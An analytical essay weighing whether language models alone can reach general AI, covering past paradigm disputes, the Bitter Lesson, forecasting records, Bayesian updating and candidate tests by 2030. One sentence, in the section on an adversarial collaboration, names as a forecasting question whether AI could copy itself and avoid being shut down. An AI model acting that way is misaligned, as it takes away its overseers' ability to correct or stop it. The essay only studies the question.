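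The most serious problem with the 20 percent estimate makes it too high for general intelligence. Seven of the eight disputes concerned a particular ability, such as recognising speech or forming past tenses, and researchers could usually agree on how to count mistakes. The only dispute still open after forty years is about whether machines and people learn language in the same way, which is harder to measure. The dispute over which paradigm will reach general intelligence also lacks an agreed measure, so the estimate fits disputes about particular tasks better than it fits this one.

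### Whether disputes now end sooner

The fastest settlement in the table is also the most recent, and there is good reason to think it might not be an exception. Many earlier disputes lasted so long because the winning method needed computers that did not exist yet. Mitchell (2026), in *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, describes a 1950s checkers program that learned by playing against itself and could beat its programmer after eight to ten hours. Decades passed before programs using versions of the same ideas beat the world champions at backgammon and Go.

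Available computing power grows a thousandfold in fifteen years if it doubles every eighteen months, but in five years if it quadruples every year. A dispute that needs more computing power to settle could therefore end three times as fast, in about six years instead of 17. Researchers can also run more experiments, and results can change quickly, as they did on ARC's second test.

However, more computation does not help people agree on what they are arguing about. Rumelhart and McClelland's critics have had excellent neural networks to examine for years, but they still disagree with their opponents about how people form the past tense. Marcus's argument about neural networks and symbols has likewise continued through eight years of very fast progress. Newell wrote of such issues that "their clarity seldom improves with time and discussion".

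Fast progress can even prolong a dispute by changing what each side defends. When o3 did well on ARC's first test, people began to argue about whether it was a language model. This didn't happen in the translation dispute, partly because a neural network was easy to tell apart from a table of phrase probabilities, and partly because Google had to choose one of them for its website. By contrast, developers of rival systems in 2026 adopt each other's methods within months, and a company can use all of the systems.

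So faster progress is a good reason to raise the estimate for narrow questions with an agreed test, perhaps well above 20 percent, but a much weaker reason to expect the dispute over general intelligence to end quickly.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton thinks that in these disputes, methods that use more computation, through search or learning, consistently end up beating methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a problem. Building in that understanding helps at first, but progress then levels off. He attributes this pattern to computation getting cheaper while researchers choose methods as if they would always have the same amount. His examples are chess, Go, speech and computer vision.

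The table mostly fits his claim, but some of that fit is automatic because the table includes three of his four examples. The four rows he does not discuss are a fairer test. Both translation disputes fit well, since each winner relied less on hand-written knowledge and more on computation than the loser. The past-tense dispute fits if the question is whether networks can do the task, but not if it is how people do it. The perceptron dispute fits only partly. Networks eventually won, but the obstacle in 1969 was the lack of a training method, and researchers overcame it in 1986 with tiny networks.

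Newell describes how many researchers in the late 1960s hoped that resolution, a single general method for proving theorems, would become the basis of all machine reasoning. Resolution treated every fact alike and had no way to use advice about a particular problem, so the number of possible steps exploded. Within a few years researchers had turned to programs with task-specific knowledge. In 1977 two of them declared that AI had moved from a paradigm of search to one of knowledge, which is almost the opposite of Sutton's lesson.

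Sutton can reply that the lesson concerns methods that keep improving as computation grows, and that resolution was not one of them. That is reasonable, but it makes the lesson harder to apply in advance, because in 1968 resolution looked like the kind of general method he recommends. The lesson also holds only "in the long run", which in chess took 47 years. It is a claim about the eventual winner, with no deadline, so a long period in which methods using hand-written knowledge lead does not refute it.

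The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that successful systems still need a great deal of human ingenuity and that people have only moved it elsewhere. His main example is the convolutional network, whose designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. This is a good objection to a simple reading of the 2012 image contest, because the winning network had more knowledge of images built into its structure than a support vector machine that compares raw pixels. Brooks adds that people also choose the architecture and label the training examples, so they still tell the machine what to learn.

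Later evidence favours Sutton on the main example. In 2020 Google researchers found that a transformer with very little of this built-in structure could match the best convolutional networks if it first trained on hundreds of millions of images, but did worse with less data. Built-in knowledge therefore substituted for data, as Sutton would expect, and was useful to anyone who didn't have enough. Moving human effort can also reduce it, because designing one architecture that works for text, images and speech takes less work than writing separate rules for each.

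Brooks's point about efficiency is stronger in one respect. He noted that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that people often need only a handful of examples where a machine needs millions. These are real weaknesses, and a test that measured energy or the number of examples needed would rank systems differently from one that counted correct answers. But he also warned that chips were improving more slowly, which would make Sutton's approach impractical. Despite the slowdown, companies have since bought far more chips and continued to train larger systems.

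The table also shows that the winning approach rarely displaces its rivals completely. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* points out that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s took nothing from statistics. Shalizi (2023), in *The Formation of the Statistical Learning Paradigm*, dates the shift to statistical methods to roughly 1985 to 2000. Yet some methods from the older period did very well afterwards. Decision trees, which classify an example by applying a series of tests to it, came out of symbolic research around 1980. Mitchell says that by 2010 they were probably among the machine learning methods most widely used commercially.

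The lesson's main weakness in the present dispute is that it gives no basis for choosing between the leading candidates. Language models, LeCun's world models and Sutton's learning agents all use general methods and large amounts of computation to learn. Someone who accepts the lesson could support any of them, and Sutton objects to language models because they depend on human writing. The lesson counts mainly against systems whose designers write most of the knowledge by hand, and few people now propose those. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's insight keeps winning but asks what range of problems it applies to. Chess, speech and translation all offered plenty of examples or a clear score, so results there are weak evidence about problems that have neither.

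### An audit of earlier forecasts

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examines whether expert forecasts are a good guide to when AI will arrive. It uses a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range.

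Experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were commonly fifty years apart, so at most one of any such pair could be close. They most often predicted that it would arrive in about twenty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34 percent) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of 33 (39 percent) among non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed covered a similar range of time horizons.

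Armstrong and Sotala's data also did not support the popular idea that experts predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They did find evidence, which they call weak, that experts tend to predict AI about twenty years ahead. One explanation they discuss is that twenty years is close enough to make a researcher's work seem relevant but too far away for anyone to check the prediction during the researcher's current career.

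The comparison with failed predictions is limited evidence against expert forecasts, because it covers only fifteen cases and Armstrong and Sotala compared the graphs by eye. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 could not have failed by 2012, so the failures come mostly from early forecasters. But the wide disagreement is enough to show that expertise did not make a predicted date reliable. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later studied five famous predictions, including the original proposal for AI research at Dartmouth, and found that experts were generally overconfident.

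Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor record of AI forecasts to forecasters rarely getting feedback. People become good at predicting things when they soon find out whether they were right. Recent forecasts are an improvement in this respect. LeCun's dates fall between 2028 and 2030, and Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage ends in 2027, so LeCun and Marcus will get some feedback while they are still working on the question. But because the deadlines are so short, their forecasts are about products and particular tasks, and only indirectly about whether a paradigm will reach general intelligence.

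Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs only a lot of work and money, which they call grind, from progress that needs a new idea. People can predict grind fairly well, such as how long a large engineering project will take, but they have almost no way to predict when someone will have an insight. A similar distinction divides the two sides today. Supporters of scaling think the remaining work is mostly grind, so they can extend a trend and name a year. Critics think at least one important idea is missing. If the critics are right, the supporters' dates will turn out wrong, but the critics have no good way to supply better ones.

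## What could be observed by 2030 that would separate the views

Critics who think AI still lacks an important idea can predict what today's methods should keep failing at until someone has that idea, even if they cannot say when that will be. Both sides can check those predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, asks whether more computing power and data will take existing architectures to AGI or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. It calls this "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting".

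Training runs that cost $10 billion or more are expected to provide the best evidence. Both sides expect the resulting models to score higher on benchmarks, so the more useful test is whether they also do well on unfamiliar reasoning problems, on working out what causes what, and on long problems with many steps. Success on these would support the scaling view, while stalling despite far more computing power would strengthen the case for a new architecture.

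This is a sensible place to look, but it is not yet a fair test, because it has no scores, date or judge. Sarma and colleagues concede that nobody has worked out how to tell real generalisation from skilful interpolation, which means filling in gaps between examples a model has already seen. Rivals also can't afford to take part. LeCun's company had raised about $1 billion by March 2026, a tenth of the cost of one such run. So the test could show that language models fall short, but not that another approach does better.

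The RAND report states that three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, drafted most of its text, and that human researchers directed, checked and revised the work. This is a reason to read it with some care, because language models are the technology under discussion. The report also calls LeCun Meta's chief AI scientist, although he had left Meta months earlier. A human author could have made the same mistake, and most of the report summarises published arguments that readers can look up.

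### Two people and the same evidence

Suppose a critic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that LLMs are sufficient for AGI, and a defender thinks there is a 90 percent chance. They both observe something that is twice as likely if LLMs are sufficient as if they are not. To update, each converts the probability into odds and multiplies by the likelihood ratio:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\text{LR}$$

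An observation that doubles the odds raises the critic's from 0.25 to 0.5, which moves the critic's probability from 20 to 33 percent. It raises the defender's odds from 9 to 18, which moves the defender's probability from 90 to 95 percent. They still disagree by more than 60 percentage points. Five independent observations of this strength multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and take the critic to 89 percent and the defender to 99.7 percent.

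Ordinary evidence can therefore bring people's views closer together, but only if the observations are independent. If one new model passes five benchmarks in the same week, a single improvement may explain all five results, and together they may provide little more evidence than one.

The two people also have to agree on the ratio. Suppose a language model solves a famous problem with the help of a symbolic proof checker. The defender thinks this result is twice as likely if LLMs are sufficient as if they are not. The critic credits the checker and thinks the result is half as likely. The defender then rises from 90 percent to 95 and the critic falls from 20 to 11, so the gap between them grows from 70 points to 84. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and more such results will push them further apart.

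Failures can be weaker evidence than successes. If a system has a 60 percent chance of passing a test when LLMs are sufficient for general intelligence and a 30 percent chance when they are not, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 and a failure has a ratio of 40/70, or 0.57. A failure would lower the critic's probability that LLMs are sufficient from 20 percent to 12.5 percent, and the defender's from 90 percent to 84 percent.

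### An attempt to find decisive questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find observations that would separate the two sides of a real disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with very good records in forecasting tournaments.

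The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking to each other. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Many participants did not credit the discussions for their changes. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not cause the remaining disagreement.

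The institute also asked them for questions that would resolve by 2030 and most change their minds. It calculated that one of the best would be expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or 5 percent. One strong candidate was whether METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the concerned group's best questions tended to be about AI safety research, while the sceptics' tended to be about deadly technologies and AI systems seeking power.

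The 5 percent figure comes from a dispute about risk, so it does not apply directly to disputes about paradigms. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that powerful AI would exist by 2100, which helps explain why questions about AI capabilities did little to separate their views. People who disagree about paradigms also disagree about capabilities, so these questions should separate their views better.

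Forecasts about mathematics suggest that these disputes can be tested. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Forecasters who thought this unlikely often argued that language models fundamentally could not do it and that entirely new architectures would be needed. Those who thought it likely mostly expected better language models to do it using tools such as Lean.

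By November 2026, mathematicians using language models had announced proofs for two of the problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose someone who thought AI needed a new architecture would have given this a 1 percent chance of happening so soon, and someone who didn't would have given it 5 percent. If the proofs stand, that fivefold difference is enough to raise the critic in the example from 20 percent to 56 percent confidence that no new architecture is needed. However, some of the doubters had said AI would need a neurosymbolic architecture, and they can point out that the Lean proof assistant is symbolic.

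### Learning on the job

Employees usually make fewer mistakes in their third month than in their first. A language model with fixed weights can improve in this way only through what its harness saves. A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) listed the inability to learn continuously among the main shortcomings of current systems, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

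To test whether a model learns on the job, an employer could give the same unfamiliar work, such as maintaining a company's accounting software, to several new employees and to one fixed version of a model. Testers would count the errors each month for six months. They would then delete the model's notes and have it repeat the last month's work. Any increase in errors would show how much the notes had helped. The version has to stay fixed because companies release better models every few months, and the improvement from a new release could be mistaken for learning.

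No public score on a test like this is known. The nearest result is from ARC-AGI-3, where a harness with better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score from about 63 to 99 percent, but the games in that test are short. Defenders of language models would predict that notes and longer contexts will keep helping over many months. Critics would predict that the gains level off, because a job teaches people a lot that they could not write down. Some critics go further and argue that developers cannot turn a model trained to imitate text into a continual learner, and would have to train one from the start.

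The phrase "without retraining" is the weak point. A company could update a model's weights every night using that day's work, which a defender would call learning and a critic would call retraining. One compromise would allow automatic updates but not ones in which an engineer chooses the data.

### Practice needed for a new skill

Testers could also measure how many hours or examples a system needs to reach the level a typical human beginner reaches after ten hours of practice. A system that needed the same amount of practice would be learning as efficiently as a person.

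The latest values depend heavily on what one counts. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra needed about half as many actions as the human baseline, a ratio of 0.5. But a person would need several hundred thousand years to read as much text as a large model trains on. The first comparison leaves out what the model learned before the game, and the second attributes all of that reading to one skill, though the model learned thousands of others from it.

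Defenders expect the ratio for new skills to stay low as the tasks get less like games, because broad knowledge makes new things easier to learn. Critics expect it to be low only where the training data covered something similar. Which side is right matters more as training text runs out. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will have used up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can generate unlimited practice in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but not in skills like calming an angry customer. If each such skill takes thousands of real examples, developers will not be able to get them by adding computing power.

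The main weakness of this measure is that outsiders seldom know whether a skill was new to a model. They can get around this by inventing skills, for example by making up a language or writing software after the model is trained. But invented skills are usually small and tidy, so good results on them may not extend to ordinary work.

### Unfamiliar physical tasks

A robot could attempt twenty household jobs in fifty homes it has never been in, with only spoken instructions. For comparison, a person would attempt the same jobs by controlling the same robot remotely. If the person succeeds where the software fails, the robot's hands are not the cause of the failure.

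The most detailed public results are still far from this. V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 65 to 80 percent of attempts to move single objects in laboratories, and it was given photographs of the intermediate steps. LeCun predicts that controllers based on language models will stay unreliable in unfamiliar places. Defenders of these controllers expect that once companies have collected enough robot data, they will improve as chatbots did.

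The chapter on robots and other embodied AI in AAAI (2025), the panel's report, partly agrees with the critics. It argues that a system cannot learn how to act from text or video alone, and that a robot can get the common sense it needs only through interaction. But it also finds no intrinsic obstacle to robots with human-level abilities, and it leaves open whether pretrained language models can help.

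A defender could lose this test without giving up the main claim, because definitions of AGI that cover only cognitive tasks do not require a machine to load a dishwasher. The two sides would first have to agree that physical work counts. They would also need a rule for deciding which paradigm gets credit when a controller combines more than one, such as crediting the paradigm first used to train the part that chooses the movements.

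### Long autonomous work

METR has the best-known measure of how long AI systems can work alone. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

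METR's figures rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The latter figure is a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, too few of which are that long. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, METR can no longer estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to one half. No figure for GPT-6 Astra is known as of early October 2026.

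Sarma and colleagues estimate that models' time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are close to four months. Growing from 16 hours in March 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours would take seven doublings. If the trend continues, models will reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 at the faster rate and in spring 2030 at the slower one. Someone who thinks language models cannot plan or remember well enough should expect growth to slow long before then, so the two views imply very different time horizons by 2030.

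Measuring such long horizons will be hard, because each data point requires paying a skilled person to spend a year on a task. The tasks are also better defined than most work, because METR has to be able to score them. In a randomised trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the trial is a good reason to measure results rather than ask users. A critic could also accept year-long horizons in software but deny that they extend to work whose results no program can check.

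### Rival designs on equal budgets

The remaining candidate is to extend the equal-budget comparison suggested for transformers and their successors to whole paradigms. The trend with size matters more than who is ahead. Suppose a language model's error falls by 20 percent with each tenfold increase in computing power, while a rival starts with 20 percent more errors but improves by 25 percent each time:

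| Computing power | Language model's error | Rival's error | Rival's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.51 | 0.51 | Slightly ahead |

A team that could afford only the first three sizes would see the rival perform worse at all three, even though the rival would be the better choice for a large run. Small laboratories can therefore produce useful evidence without spending $10 billion, provided the trends continue at larger sizes.

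No one is known to have made such a comparison of a language model, a JEPA and an agent that learns from experience. Defenders predict that language models will keep or extend their lead, and critics predict that a rival will at least catch up. Choosing what to measure is difficult. A JEPA does not predict text, so the usual measure of error for language models does not apply to it, and any set of tasks will suit one design better than another. Engineers have also been tuning transformers since 2017, so a new design could lose because nobody has yet found the right settings for it.

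### How much these observations could move people

The probabilities below are guesses, meant to show which results would be most informative. For each result, the first number is the probability of observing it by the end of 2030 if LLMs are sufficient for AGI, and the second is the probability if they are not.

| Observation | If sufficient | If not | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it does not |
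|---|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM learns a new job over six months about as well as an employee | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| An LLM learns new skills with at most ten times a person's practice | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| A controller built on an LLM does housework in unfamiliar homes almost as well as a remote human operator | 35% | 15% | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| LLMs complete year-long software projects half the time | 75% | 45% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
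| A rival design catches up with LLMs as both grow, on equal budgets | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 1.3 |

If these guesses are right, success at learning a job would be the best evidence for sufficiency. Success at long software projects would be weaker evidence because many critics also expect it. For the same reason, failure at those projects would most damage the defenders' case.

Assuming the observations were independent, if the first four happened and the fifth did not, the critic's estimate would rise from 20 percent to about 92 percent. If all five went the other way, the defender's estimate would fall from 90 percent to about 37 percent. It would stay that high because the sufficiency claim has no deadline, so LLMs could still succeed later. The real changes would be smaller because the observations are not independent. For instance, better memory would help with both new jobs and long projects.

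### Tests that wear out before 2030

A test that separates the two sides in 2026 may be useless by 2030. One reason is contamination, where a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised 30 percent of the answers and can work out half of the rest. It would score 65 percent on the test but only 50 percent on new questions. Critics can also cite contamination to dismiss a high score, often without being able to show that it occurred.

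The other reason is saturation, when scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. GPT-3 scored about 44 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 2020. By 2024 several models scored over 86 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts score. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions written by experts, rose from about 8 percent for OpenAI's o1 to 37 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

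Errors in the answer key make saturation worse. If 5 percent of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 percent, and a model that makes a mistake on one question in fifty scores about 93 percent. The second model could be far less dependable over a long task, but on a test of 200 questions, a gap that small between their scores could easily be due to chance.

The way testers score a task can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a model passes a 20-step task only when it gets every step right, its pass rate goes from 12 to 82 to 98 percent as its reliability per step goes from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent. Someone who saw only the pass rates might think the model had suddenly acquired a new ability. Testers should therefore also record partial progress.

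Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that add new questions every month, tests that generate questions as they run, and private question sets with strict access controls. These help, though developers can practise on the type of question a generator produces, and a private question is no longer fully private once a tester sends it to a company's server. People making a bet that ends in 2030 would be safer agreeing on how to write the test than on the test itself. A neutral group could write the tasks in 2030 and try them on people to check the difficulty. It could also test a saved model from 2026 on them to see whether they were harder than the old tasks.

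### If a language model invents its successor

Sarma and colleagues describe a stronger view, held by some critics, that current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the architecture that would. On this view, the necessary ideas require creative leaps that only people can make reliably. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 research agenda, lists the related open question of whether training on human data confines a model to human concepts. It also asks how much we can learn about the next paradigm from the features that today's architectures lack.

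Suppose that in 2029 a language model designs a new type of system that does not learn by predicting text, and that this system reaches AGI first. The stronger view would be wrong, because a language model would have come up with the new design. But since the system that reached AGI was not an LLM, the claim that LLMs would get there first would be false, and the claim that they are sufficient would still be unproven. LeCun or Sutton could say that they had been right about what AGI needs, and a defender of scaling could say that scaling had led to AGI anyway.

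The defender's reply is stronger than it first appears, because a model that could do all of AI research by itself, including choosing the problem, would already meet some definitions of AGI. The LLM might then have reached AGI before its successor did. If people chose the problem and the LLM ran experiments for them, it was a tool, and the credit belongs mostly to the people. Most real cases will probably fall between these two.

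Evidence on how much research AI can do by itself is limited. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which AI agents beat human experts at short research-engineering tasks, but people made better use of extra time. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) is sceptical that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The two sides could avoid much of the argument by asking separately which paradigm the first AGI belongs to and who or what designed it, and by having the laboratory record who proposed each important idea.

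### What researchers and traders think

Opinion surveys show what researchers believe, but they cannot settle the dispute. The AAAI panel asked researchers whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76 percent said this was unlikely or very unlikely. Fortune (2025) presented the result as evidence that most academics in the field agree with LeCun.

That goes somewhat beyond the result. The question covers all current approaches, so anyone who answered "unlikely" was also doubting today's world models. It is also about scaling and does not mention the step-by-step improvements that the sufficiency claim allows. Of the 475 people in the survey, 67 percent were academics and 53 percent were in North America. They chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 percent answered those on embodied AI and 36 percent those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If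 about a third also answered the questions on AGI, the 76 percent comes from roughly 160 people who had an interest in the subject. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before most of the results that the scaling case now relies on.

A newer survey found less doubt about current methods, though its wording and sample differ. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of these, 52.4 percent said AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 percent said current methods might be enough, and 19.4 percent said they were enough.

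Of the same researchers, 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists and another 43.7 percent expected it within five years, for a total of 68 people. At least 19 of them must also be among the 54 who said that AGI needs a breakthrough. So people who doubt current methods do not always think AGI is far off, because some expect the missing idea to arrive soon. More people said that AGI exists than said that current methods are enough to build it, which suggests that some had not thought hard about the questions.

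According to *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, November 2026), a new report from Stanford University's long-running study of AI says that scaling is hitting limits. This is another expert judgement rather than a test result, and expert judgement has recently been too cautious, at least on mathematics.

A Manifold market covers a narrower question, whether the first AGI will be a transformer, and an undated copy shows a price of 51 percent. The market will be cancelled if there is no AGI by 2049, so the price doesn't measure how likely AGI is. It doesn't measure confidence in language models either, because a world model built from transformer layers would count as a yes, and a language model built mostly from state-space layers would count as a no. If the architecture is unclear, the market goes by the developer's description, which gives the developer some influence over the result.

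### Forecast dates and the 2030 window

Most forecasts put AGI after 2030, but the dates vary with the definition:

| Forecasters | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
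| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

The superforecaster and expert panel forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Sarma and colleagues report the 2023 survey, which appeared in a journal only in 2025. Aguilera Briones notes that the survey also gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027.

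The median date for that milestone was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, in 2022. Sarma and colleagues say that rewording a question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years, so a shift of this size may not mean that experts changed their minds. Experts also disagree a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

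Readers can also mistake what a forecast measures. On average, the panel's experts expected 23 percent of panelists to say that the world of 2030 best matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first presented this as a 23 percent probability that the scenario would happen. According to *Introducing LEAP*, it corrected the wording after critics pointed out that the experts had not been asked for a probability.

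With dates like these, the absence of AGI at the end of 2030 would be weak evidence against LLMs. Someone who denies that LLMs are sufficient is certain that none will have reached AGI by then. A defender who expects AGI in the 2040s might put the chance of that at 85 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.85, which lowers the defender's confidence in LLMs only from 90 percent to 88. If the defender had instead given AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030, the same 90 percent would fall to 82. Defenders who named early dates would therefore lose the most confidence, but even they could reasonably go on believing that LLMs will reach AGI.
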